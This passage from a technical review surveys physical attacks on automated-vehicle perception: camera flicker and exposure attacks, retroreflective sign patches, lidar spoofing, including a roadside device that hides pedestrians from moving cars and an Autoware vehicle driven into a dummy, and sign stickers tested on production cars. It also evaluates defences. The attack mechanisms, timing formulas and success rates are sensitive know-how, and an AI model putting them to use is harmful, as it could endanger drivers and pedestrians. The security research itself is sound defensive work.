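A driver would not see the individual pulses but would notice a bright lamp pointed at the car. The attack is also weak at a distance and in daylight. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from about 60 units in darkness to 6 at 27 lux, which is well below the light level at sunrise. An approaching car would leave the useful range within seconds, so the results apply more to a stationary vehicle at night than to normal driving.

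Domeke and colleagues suggest checking the exposures before merging them and discarding any whose brightness doesn't fit. In 756 simulated night scenes, their software found every corrupted exposure, rejected no clean ones, and reduced the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. But the researchers always corrupted the longest of three exposures, and an attacker might disturb more than one. Oncoming headlights or a sudden exit from a tunnel might also make a good exposure look wrong.

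### Headlights and emergency lights

The light that changes the image can come from the victim's own headlights. Road signs are retroreflective, which means they send light back towards its source and so look bright to a driver at night. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) put small retroreflective patches on signs, in the same colours as the areas they covered. The patches blend in by day, but at night headlights make them stand out from the rest of the sign and change the network's output.

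In simulation, the patches fooled sign recognition at least 93.4% of the time at 35 m. They also succeeded at least 60% of the time against the factory-fitted systems in a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan E-Note. This is stronger evidence of a practical risk than there is for the other attacks in this section, because the researchers tested production cars and the attacker needs no equipment at the roadside when the car passes. In a user study, people rated the patched signs 2.04 on a five-point scale of unnaturalness, compared with 1.81 for ordinary signs and at least 3.69 for earlier patches. However, the driver sits close to the headlights and may well see the patches light up, whereas they would not see an infrared spot. The patches' main advantage is that pedestrians and road crews are less likely to notice and remove them.

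As a defence, Tsuruoka and colleagues put one polarising filter on the light source and another on the camera. This stopped at least 75% of attacks on stop and speed-limit signs that used patches made of tiny prisms, which modern road signs also use. A car maker would have to check that the filters let through enough light from the real sign for the camera to read it.

Emergency vehicles can disturb a detector without any attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) compares images of a vehicle from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The detector SSD's confidence in recognising the vehicle fell from 0.98 with its emergency lights off to 0.03 with them on, far below any normal detection threshold. Flare from the lights changes the balance of bright and dark areas in the image, and the effect varies between frames as the lights flash. It occurs mainly in the dark.

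SSD is not Tesla's software, so the comparison does not show that the Tesla would have missed the vehicle. Tracking might also bridge the gaps between flashes. Still, this failure deserves at least as much attention as the deliberate attacks, because emergency vehicles often stop on the road at night and the error can occur without an attacker. An ODD may record darkness and the presence of emergency vehicles, but it is unlikely to include the flashing pattern that the detector's errors depend on.

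### Film and scratches on the sensor

An attacker who can touch the car can alter the sensor's view directly. In *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, presented in August 2026, researchers from Munich placed tape over a camera or lidar, as Laskov (2026) describes in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*. Both sensors are usually within reach on a parked car, and an owner may not check them before driving off. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, study related tampering, in which scratches on the camera's optics turn bright lights into streaks.

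The need for physical access makes such attacks harder to carry out on many cars, but the film or scratch stays on the vehicle and can affect every scene. Regular cleaning and inspection would probably find some of these changes. Fleet operators can require such checks more easily than manufacturers can expect them of private owners.

### Which defences work against which effects

An infrared filter does nothing against GhostStripe or the pulsed lamp, because both use visible light. A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, removes the stripes. Guo and colleagues also suggest exposing the rows in random order, which would scatter the stripes across the image, but the extra light would remain. Neither measure protects HDR merging if the camera still takes its exposures one after another, but a sensor that captures bright and dark detail at the same time would. Domeke and colleagues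 propose small random shifts in the exposure times, but they did not test this, and the shifts could interfere with systems that rely on regular timing. None of these changes would help against a retroreflective patch, which changes the visible light coming from the sign.

GhostStripe would often fail against a second camera with a different lens or exposure time, since the attacker tunes the flicker to one camera. The benefit depends on how the software combines the two cameras' images. Apollo's traffic-light recognition, for example, gives priority to one camera and uses the other as a backup, so an attacker could target the first. Lidar can still detect a cone or a pedestrian when the camera image goes dark. Software could catch many false sign readings by checking them against a map of known signs, except where the map is out of date or roadworks have changed the speed limit.

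## Lidar spoofing on the bench and against moving vehicles

A lidar can catch many camera errors, but it relies on timing its own laser pulses, and an attacker can corrupt that timing by sending other pulses. The attack laser is infrared, so people nearby can't see it, and a description of the weather, light and road wouldn't reveal it.

### How a false pulse becomes a point

A lidar computes the distance to a surface as

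d = c · t / 2

Here t is the delay between firing and echo, and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 m per nanosecond. Dividing by two accounts for the trip out and back. An echo after 66.7 ns means a surface 10 m away, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 cm. The lidar combines each distance with the direction of the pulse to get the point's position.

A lidar receiver responds to any strong enough light of the right wavelength that arrives during its detection window. If a false pulse arrives 66.7 ns after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 10 m away, even if the road there is empty. A false pulse that is stronger than a real echo can replace it.

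In the simplest attack, a relay, the attacker receives a pulse from the lidar and sends a copy back. Suppose the attacker is at distance D and waits for a time δ before replying. The copy arrives 2D/c + δ after the lidar fired, so the point appears at

d = D + c · δ / 2

Since δ can't be negative, a relay can never place a point nearer to the lidar than the attacker is. With a scanning lidar, the point also lies in the attacker's direction, because the pulse reaches the attacker only while the lidar is pointing that way.

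To place a false point closer to the lidar than the attacker is, the attacker has to fire before the lidar's pulse arrives. Suppose an attacker 20 m away wants a false point at 10 m. The false pulse must reach the lidar 66.7 ns after the lidar fires, and light takes 66.7 ns to travel 20 m, so the attacker has to fire at the same instant as the lidar and must predict when that will be. In a synchronised attack, the attacker detects some of the lidar's pulses and uses its known scanning pattern to predict the next ones.

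Removal attacks usually work by moving an object's real points somewhere else. A synchronised attack can move them to within the sensor's minimum range, typically a metre or less, where most lidars discard points.

An unsynchronised removal attack doesn't need to predict when the lidar will fire, because the attacker sends pulses so often that one arrives during every measurement. If the pulses are a time T apart, the first one arrives at a random moment within T after the lidar fires, and the false distance falls anywhere between 0 and cT/2. The points that outlined a car scatter along their lines of sight and no longer form a car shape that the detector can find.

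### From ten points to thousands

According to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), Petit and colleagues demonstrated the first lidar spoofing attack in 2015. Their relay attack injected at least 200 points, but only farther from the lidar than the attacker. In 2017, Shin and colleagues introduced synchronised spoofing, which could place points nearer to the lidar than the attacker, but only about ten of them. They also tried to hide objects with a strong continuous laser, which concealed a metal plate about 40 cm across for less than four seconds.

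A real vehicle just ahead returns about 2,000 points, but Cao and colleagues could spoof only 60. Their 2019 method, Adv-LiDAR, computes an arrangement of a few points that a particular network detects as a vehicle, much as an attacker computes a printed patch. It requires knowing the network's parameters. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) reports that the false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 m in front of Baidu's Apollo driving system. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) gives a claimed success rate of 75% and says that Cao's team had found machine-learning detectors difficult to fool by spoofing.

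*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised the number of spoofed points to 200, with an attack that no longer needed the network's parameters. In 2023, Cao and colleagues removed points instead, moving about 4,000 of them inside the sensor's minimum range, which was enough to hide a pedestrian.

Nearly all of this work used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, which dates from 2016, so it was unclear whether the attacks would work on the lidars in newer vehicles.

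### Nine sensors compared

Sato and colleagues tested nine lidars, three older models and six newer ones. With better optics and timing, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's data across more than 80 degrees, enough to draw a complete car, a person or text. Individual points were off by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm from frame to frame, corresponding to timing errors of roughly 0.7 and 2.3 ns. On this sensor, an attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detection network, because the false points have the shape of a real car. Several software defences had assumed that no attacker could inject such a pattern.

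Cao's team had injected fewer points by day than at night, but Sato's team found that outdoor light made no difference. The evidence for this is unclear because Sato's team describe the outdoor test as a daytime one but give the light level as 70 lux, which is darker than sunrise. If that figure is right, the test is weak evidence about sunshine. If it is a typo for 70,000 lux, using a lidar only in bright conditions would not protect it from spoofing.

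The VLP-16 was also the only sensor on which the attacker could choose the pattern. The VLP-32c, another older model, fires two pulses at once, so a false pulse affects both measurements and the false points come in pairs at equal distances. Each of the six newer sensors had one of two features that manufacturers added to keep neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other.

The first feature, timing randomisation, varies the interval between pulses. If the lidar fires Δt earlier or later than the attacker predicted, the false point lands c · Δt / 2 away from its intended position. A few nanoseconds are enough to distort the shape of a spoofed car, and on some sensors the timing varies by hundreds of nanoseconds.

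The second, pulse fingerprinting, lets the sensor check whether an echo is its own. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and appears to use the gap between them as a code. It rejects returns with the wrong gap.

The table shows how many points Sato and colleagues could inject or remove on seven of the sensors. The percentages are shares of the points within the horizontal range that the attack reached. The injection attack was synchronised on the two older sensors but used random pulses on the newer ones, where the attacker therefore could not choose the distances. The removal attack was unsynchronised on every sensor.

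| Sensor | Relevant feature | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 (98.5%) | 5,358 (78.1%) |
| VLP-32c | Two pulses at once | 9,711 (82.9%) | 8,778 (72.2%) |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 (79.9%) | about 19,200 (79.9%) |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 (19.4%) | 4,108 (24.8%) |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 (0.1%) | about 206,000 (91.3%) |
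| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 (43.8%) | 28 (43.8%) |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprinting | 113 (2.1%) | 113 (2.1%) |

Some of the low figures are due mostly to the limits of the attack laser rather than to the security features. The laser covered only part of the Helios's unusually tall field of view. In the middle, where cars and pedestrians appear, removal worked about as well as on the other sensors. The OS1-32 uses an uncommon wavelength for which the team could not buy a strong enough laser. That protection would weaken if more manufacturers adopted the wavelength and suitable lasers became easier to get.

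The team then simulated the effect on object detectors. Without randomisation, a false car fooled five detectors trained on the same dataset between 80% and 100% of the time. Randomisation lowered the average success rate to between 16% and 34%, depending on the detector. Fingerprinting helped much less against injection. About 100 random points of the false car could still get through, and success fell by only 3% on average.

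The training data mattered as much as the sensor. When trained on the nuScenes dataset, PointPillars, a widely used detector, reported the false car every time, however strong the randomisation. The version in Apollo, trained on Baidu's own data, reported it 10% of the time on average. The nuScenes version can recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps it detect real cars that are mostly hidden from view but also makes it mistake scattered false points for a car.

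These simulations may overstate the protection from randomisation. They use distance errors about twice as large as the paper's own formula gives for its measured firing intervals. For the Helios, a standard deviation of 5 ns should produce an error of 0.75 m, but the simulation used 1.5 m. But an attacker who has to predict several pulses ahead would accumulate errors, so the true error could also be larger.

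The result was the opposite for removal attacks. Timing randomisation can't stop the unsynchronised attack, which doesn't rely on predicting the timing. Outdoors, this attack hid five real cars from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. But fingerprinting left most of an object's points in place, and with it removal succeeded 63% less often than on the VLP-16.

Sato and colleagues also ran Apollo in a driving simulator, where it approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the removal began at least 18 m from the car, Apollo hit it in all ten runs at each distance with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. With the XT32, it had no collisions in 70 runs. The attack still fooled the detector in up to 32% of cases on that sensor, but Apollo probably kept tracking the car through the missed detections.

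### Getting past the fingerprint

The XT32's good result did not last. In February 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented a removal attack designed for fingerprinted sensors. A lidar has to tolerate small errors in the gap between its two pulses. If T_α is this tolerance and T_A the interval between the attacker's pulses, the chance of a match is ideally

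min(1, T_α / T_A)

Faster pulses match more often, but they also overheat the laser and weaken its output until the real echo is stronger. The new attack sends rapid pulses only while the lidar is scanning the target and lets the laser cool the rest of the time. The attacker needs to know roughly when the lidar faces the target, but not the timing of each pulse, which makes this a grey-box attack.

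On the bench, the attack removed 96% of the points from the XT32 and all of them from another fingerprinted sensor, the Hesai AT128, within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. The earlier unsynchronised attack removed at most 20%. Outdoors, a parked car 12 m from the XT32 disappeared from Apollo's detections 98% of the time over 15 seconds. Attacking a wider angle gives the laser less time to cool, and at 60 degrees the attack removed only 38% of the XT32's points. It can therefore hide a car or a pedestrian more easily than a whole street.

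### A vehicle at 60 km/h

Before Sato and colleagues' study, no spoofing test in the literature they surveyed had tracked a lidar moving faster than 5 km/h or attacked one from more than 15 m away. Speed and distance make the attack harder because the laser has to stay on a small sensor. At 100 m, an aiming error of one degree makes the laser miss by 1.7 m. The team built a roadside device that locates a lidar by its infrared light and turns to follow it. The device works with different lidar models and at distances of up to 110 m.

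The team tested it on a private road. A pedestrian stood 2 m to the side of the lane and 10 m from the device. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof past both at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The team recorded the lidar data and measured how often a detector missed the pedestrian.

The table gives results at 60 km/h for the Livox Horizon, which randomises its timing, and the AT128, which uses fingerprinting. The figures without an attack are the share of detections that failed in ordinary drives.

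| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

On the Horizon, the attack clearly caused the misses. It succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. At that speed, a car that first detected the pedestrian at 20 m and took half a second to respond would travel 8 m before braking. Higher speeds did not weaken the attack, so the device evidently tracked the car well enough.

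The result for the AT128 is much weaker at close range. Between 20 and 30 m, the detector missed the pedestrian 50% of the time under attack and 51% of the time without it. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to scans in which their device did not receive the lidar's light and so did not fire. The figures from 40 m outwards are better evidence that fingerprinting can fail on a moving vehicle, because the detector worked fairly well there without the attack.

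The team also injected a false wall in front of a car moving at 60 km/h. This test used the older VLP-32c, whose timing is predictable. The attack produced an average of 1,016 points when the car was 20 to 30 m from the wall and 676 points at 10 to 20 m. The false points come in pairs at equal distances, which hardly matters for a flat wall, so a wall is probably a suitable shape to inject into this sensor.

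### The Autoware test

A person was driving the car at 60 km/h, so the detector's mistakes could not affect its movement. For a closed-loop test, Sato and colleagues used a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar, controlled by the open-source driving system Autoware. They placed an inflatable dummy car the size of an SUV on a private road at night.

Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m before the dummy. During the removal attack, it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it. In a separate test, the team injected a false wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there throughout the attack. These were the first physical tests in which lidar spoofing changed the movement of a vehicle running a driving system.

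The vehicle reached only 5 km/h in the removal test and 15 km/h in the injection test. The low speed made the removal attack harder in one way, because the dummy had to stay hidden for longer. The high-speed tests covered the aiming and the low-speed tests covered the driving system's response, but no test combined the two because the team's site was too small. The tests therefore don't show whether the device could aim accurately enough to crash a driverless car at speed, or what the car would do if a detection flickered on and off during hard braking.

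The results also depend on the sensor and software. The VLP-32c has neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting, and Autoware found obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points. Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial driverless car, which has several kinds of sensor and may have unpublished protections.

Their device turns only sideways, so they assume a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. They argue that most high-speed driving is on such roads and that adding vertical tracking would not be difficult. Both arguments are reasonable, but a bumpy surface, a bend or another vehicle blocking the beam could still interrupt the attack at a critical moment. The attacker also needs more than $10,000 of equipment and the skill to build and run it.

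Before publication, Sato and colleagues reported the weakness to five lidar suppliers and eight companies developing automated driving. One car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate the effects.

### Interference, localisation and radar

*PhantomLiDAR* (2024) attacked lidar with electromagnetic interference, which disturbs the electrical signals inside the sensor instead of sending false light through its window. The attack injected 16,000 points, according to *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026). An optical filter would not block such a signal, though metal shielding might. The point count alone does not show how precisely an attacker can shape the points or from how far away.

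Lidar also tells many automated vehicles where they are. The software compares each scan with a map or with earlier scans and looks for the position and heading R, s that best align the two, typically by minimising something like

Σ_i ‖ R·p_i + s − m_i ‖²

Here p_i is a point in the scan and m_i is the matching point on the map. False points that resemble a shifted wall pull the estimate towards them. With no rotation and no rejection of bad matches, if 20% of the points fit a position 1 m to the side, the estimate moves by 0.2 × 1 m = 20 cm.

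Places with many distinctive features are harder to attack because the real points outweigh the false ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) tries to overcome this with false shapes that move over time to steer the matching software. It reports much higher success in cities and indoors, where earlier spoofing often failed. Its proposed defence compares the lidar result with dead reckoning, which estimates movement from the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation, measurements that a laser can't change. Dead reckoning drifts over time, so it works better for noticing a sudden false movement than for replacing lidar on a long drive.

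Radar is open to a similar attack in principle. If the radar's chirp rises in frequency at rate S, an echo from distance d differs in frequency from the outgoing signal by f = 2Sd/c. An attacker who transmits a delayed copy of the chirp changes f, which produces a false distance. Timing is again the main difficulty, because the copy has to match the victim's chirp closely. Sato and colleagues cite two earlier studies of radar weaknesses. Yan, Xu and Liu presented contactless attacks on several kinds of car sensor in 2016, and Miura and colleagues described a low-cost way to spoof the distance measured by a millimetre-wave radar in 2019. Adding a radar therefore does not guarantee a reliable check on the lidar, but an attacker would have to spoof the radar so that its readings agree with the false lidar data.

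### ATLAS and the newer detectors

Most spoofing studies tested detectors that process one scan at a time. Newer detectors combine several scans or add camera images, which might help them recognise a sudden phantom or keep track of a car that has just vanished. Existing robustness tests had covered weather, sensor noise and missing beams, but not deliberate spoofing. Zhang and colleagues built ATLAS to test how these newer detectors handle it. They altered the lidar data in 195 recorded drives from Waymo's public dataset and ran nine detectors on the result.

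For injection, they took the points of real cars from other scenes and inserted them 15 to 20 m ahead, removing any real points that the phantom would have blocked. For removal, they deleted points around a real car at the rates that Sato's team had measured on the AT128. Attacks and clean periods alternated every 3.2 seconds. An injection succeeded if the detector drew a box that closely matched the phantom, and a removal succeeded if no box closely matched the real car.

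The table shows five of the nine detectors. Accuracy is the usual score on unaltered data. The injection column is for a stationary phantom of 500 to 1,000 points, and the removal columns give the width of the attacked area.

| Detector | Input | Accuracy | Injection success | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 scan | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| LoGoNet | 1 scan and camera | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
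| CenterPoint-4f | 4 scans | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 scans | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Detectors that used several scans were better at finding hidden cars but more likely to report phantom objects. Their advantage against removal depended on how many of the targeted points the attack deleted. At 20 degrees, where the simulation deleted all of them, even 32 scans of history hardly helped. At 60 degrees, where a tenth of the points survived, PTT still found the car about half the time.

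Earlier scans helped these detectors less than their designs suggest. In one removal test, attacking only the current scan raised CenterPoint-4f's failure rate from zero to about 47%, while attacking only the three older scans raised it to about 15%. The detector relied mainly on the current scan and used the older ones to refine its output.

The LoGoNet result suggests that combining camera and lidar data does not necessarily prevent spoofing. ATLAS changes only the lidar data, so the camera images still showed the real road, yet the phantom succeeded slightly more often than with CenterPoint, which doesn't use a camera. LoGoNet was the only fusion detector tested, and a design with a separate camera detector might do better against removal attacks. An attacker could also target the camera and lidar together.

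Zhang and colleagues suggest that a common training method explains why accurate detectors accept more phantoms. Developers copy the points of cars from one scene and paste them into others to give the network more examples, which closely resembles an injection attack. To separate this from the effect of memory, the team added an early memory stage to another detector. This made removal attacks less successful but most injection attacks more successful, by up to six percentage points. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. Training the same detector with and without pasted cars would test it more directly.

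ATLAS measures only detection, and the team has not checked its rankings with real spoofing hardware. The removal figures count only the scans in which the simulated attack fired, so they overstate how often a car would stay hidden during a whole attack. Still, a simple confidence threshold probably would not solve the problem of phantom cars, because at least a fifth of them scored above 0.7 for most detectors and settings.

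An attacker may be able to hide a car without removing all of its lidar points. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) calculates which parts of a car's point cloud contribute most to its detection, and finds that they lie mainly along certain edges and corners. In simulation, targeting these parts first reduced detection by over 15 percentage points more than earlier methods did, while disturbing 25% to 50% fewer slices of the scan. A narrower attack would ease the overheating that limits removal on fingerprinted sensors, but hitting such small areas on a moving car would require better aim.

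### Detecting an attack and what protection costs

Timing randomisation has the least effect on the lidar's operation of the protections that Sato and colleagues assessed. It adds no laser power, has little effect on speed and does not shorten the lidar's range. They recommend it for all future lidars. It prevents an attacker from making a chosen object appear, but tests on the Horizon showed that unsynchronised attacks can still remove real objects from the sensor's view.

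A stronger fingerprint needs more pulses per measurement, and eye safety limits the total laser power. With N pulses, each can have only 1/N of the power. The strength of an echo falls with the square of the distance, so the range shrinks to about

R / √N

A lidar that reaches 200 m with one pulse would reach about 141 m with two and 100 m with four. At motorway speed, that loss could cause more accidents than spoofing would. Wavelengths around 1,550 nm are safer for the eye, so they would allow more power. A code that needs few pulses would also help. Shin and colleagues had earlier proposed overlapping sensors, a narrower receiving angle and pulses in random directions, but acknowledged that each had drawbacks.

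Software can detect a removal attack more easily than it can undo one. The attack leaves random points across part of the scan, which rarely happens otherwise, so a program could measure this disorder and raise an alarm. It would need testing for false alarms in heavy snow and spray, which also produce scattered points. A well-formed phantom car would not trigger the alarm, so the alarm and timing randomisation complement each other.

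Once the points are random, the point cloud no longer contains enough information to reconstruct the scene. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore uses the full waveform, the complete record of the light that reached the receiver. A lidar normally reduces this record to one or two distances and discards the rest, which may still contain the real echo. Keeping the full waveform requires storing and processing far more data for every pulse.

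A car that detects an attack on its lidar can still respond even if it cannot recover the scene. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down, as a human driver should when visibility is poor, and relying on other sensors where possible. This would make a collision less likely and less severe, but it would also let an attacker slow or stop a driverless car by jamming its lidar. The manufacturer therefore has to decide how long the car should wait and whether it can leave the area safely without lidar.

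## A survey of commercial cars with published sign attacks

The best-known demonstration of a sign attack on specific production cars is McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Researchers at the security company computed stickers that made their own classifier misread a 35 mph sign. They then showed a stickered sign to a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which used a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera to read speed limits. Both cars read the sign as 85 mph. The researchers gradually reduced the stickers to a short strip of black tape on the 3, and the display still showed 85.

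By then the attack no longer used a computed pattern and only changed the shape of a digit slightly. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Mobileye replied that a person could also have misread the sign. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice the tape, but does not report which number they read. A driver who read 85 would probably doubt it on a 35 mph road.

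On these Teslas, a driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the detected limit. In McAfee's test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the researchers braked well before it reached that speed. The 50 mph in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* is the difference between the two limits, and the car gained less speed than that.

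McAfee also did very limited testing on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera at the time, which did not appear to misread the sign. The weakness may therefore not have carried over even to a newer camera from the same supplier. McAfee's Steve Povolny told Fortune (2020) that attackers were unlikely to use the method before cars became truly autonomous.

Two other teams tested their signs on one car each. Harman engineers at first expected fewer than 5% of their computed signs to transfer to a commercial system (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*). In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Jia, Lu and colleagues drove an unnamed new car past an ordinary speed-limit sign and two altered versions. The car displayed "40" only after passing the ordinary sign. The team later confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had made only one drive per attack.

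Published tests of sign attacks cover very few car models, and researchers are more likely to publish a test that worked than one that failed. A collection of single-car reports therefore probably makes cars look more vulnerable than they are.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues tried the same published attacks on four borrowed or rented cars, which they call C1 to C4. They had agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, so they list five models, one of which is a decoy: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

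The team estimates that the cars represent at least 33.2% of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure includes the sales of all five brands, and the team tested only four. If the fifth car, the decoy, is the Toyota, the share falls to about 19%, and if it is the Mazda, to about 30%. The estimate also assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells. But the team probably overestimated the total number of equipped cars, which would make the true share larger.

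Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between networks in physical tests: RP2, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and the one by Jia and colleagues. None had available code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. On the original target networks, the rebuilt versions hid the sign in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor reproduction therefore probably doesn't explain the failures on the cars.

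The team computed each attack on two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, which gave six patterns for each sign. They tested these on five pairings of car and sign, driving each of the 30 combinations three times. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 m from the sign. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and just after passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

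| Attack | Computed on | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, 25 mph | C3, 25 mph | C4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv5 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | YOLOv5 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLOv5 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
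| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. It succeeded every time in the other two, both against C2's stop-sign recognition, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%.

RP2 had the lowest of these transfer rates, yet one of its patterns worked every time on C2. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest rate and had fooled a production car in its original test, but it failed on all four cars here. An attack's transfer rate between open networks therefore poorly predicted whether it would work on a particular car.

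The 51.6% and 6.67% figures count different things, so the drop between them does not measure how much more robust commercial networks are. The original papers counted the frames in which a network missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives in which the sign never appeared on the display when it should have. A car might miss the sign in half the frames and still display it.

Three drives per combination is also a small sample. At 95% confidence, an attack that fails on all three drives could have a true success rate as high as 63%, and one that succeeds on all three could have a rate as low as 37%. But no combination gave a mixed result, which would be surprising if many of the true rates were near 50%. The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether a pattern works on a particular car, and much less on chance during the drive.

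### How the cars remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing earlier detections. To test this, they parked each car, held up a sign by the roadside for one or three seconds, hid it, and then waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past the spot. If the car had stored the detection, it would keep displaying a stop sign until it passed the spot, or display a speed limit just after passing it. Otherwise, it would display no sign.

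C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every run, even when it had been visible for one second and then hidden for 60, far longer than ordinary object tracking lasts. These cars also changed their displays when they reached the sign's former position rather than after a fixed time, so they must have stored roughly where the sign was. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorisation. The information could not have come from a map, because no map would show a sign placed temporarily on a car park roof.

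The design makes sense for ordinary driving, since a lorry may block the camera's view of a sign that still applies. It also means an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to keep the car from detecting it even briefly.

Memory does not explain all the failed attacks. In every run, C1 no longer had the stop sign in memory after 20 seconds, yet all six patterns failed against it. It may have stored the sign for less than 20 seconds, or its network may have recognised the altered signs. C2 did keep stop signs in memory, so the two successful patterns must have prevented it from detecting the sign at any point in the approach.

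### Every chance or only one

Suppose the car has k separate moments at which it could detect and remember a sign. Let h_i be the probability that a hiding attack works at moment i, and a_i the probability that an appearing attack does. If the moments are independent,

P(hiding succeeds) = h_1 × h_2 × … × h_k

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2) … (1 − a_k)

A hiding attack that must work at all ten moments, and works 90% of the time at each, succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment has the same 35% chance of failing at all ten, so it works at least once about 65% of the time. The appearing attack is therefore nearly twice as likely to fool the car, even though its single-frame success rate is one-ninth that of the hiding attack.

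Neighbouring moments are not independent, because the pattern, light and viewing angle hardly change between them. If the result were the same at all ten moments, hiding would succeed 90% of the time and appearing 10%. The figures for a real approach probably lie between these and the ones that assume independence.

How an attack's success varies with distance also matters. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an attack never works in the first half of the car's approach and always works in the second, so its average success rate is 50% for both hiding and appearing attacks. But a car that remembers signs will always detect the real sign in the first half, so hiding it always fails. The car will also always accept a false sign in the second half, so making one appear always succeeds.

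The team turned this reasoning into two scores, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = ∏_i (f_i)^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − ∏_i (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt))

Here d is the distance from which the network can detect the sign. This distance is divided into n equal stretches, and f_i is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. The car travels at speed v and needs time t to detect and memorise a sign, so it has d/(vt) chances to do so in the whole approach, or d/(nvt) in each stretch.

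The result depends heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The parked-car test showed that one second is enough, but not whether a shorter time would be. At 25 mph, a car covers 30 m in about 2.7 seconds. If a hiding attack works in 90% of frames over that distance, its score is 75% when t is one second but only 0.3% when t is 0.05 seconds, about one camera frame. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over this range of times and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, so their figures are useful for comparing attacks but are not precise predictions for any car.

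The formula also suggests that the low speed of the rooftop tests made the attacks less likely to succeed. At 5 mph, a car takes 13.4 seconds to cover 30 m. With t at one second, the same hiding attack would score 24% at 5 mph and 75% at 25 mph. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore have worked at normal speed, although a pattern that the car recognises easily would fail at any speed.

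### What the new scores do to earlier claims

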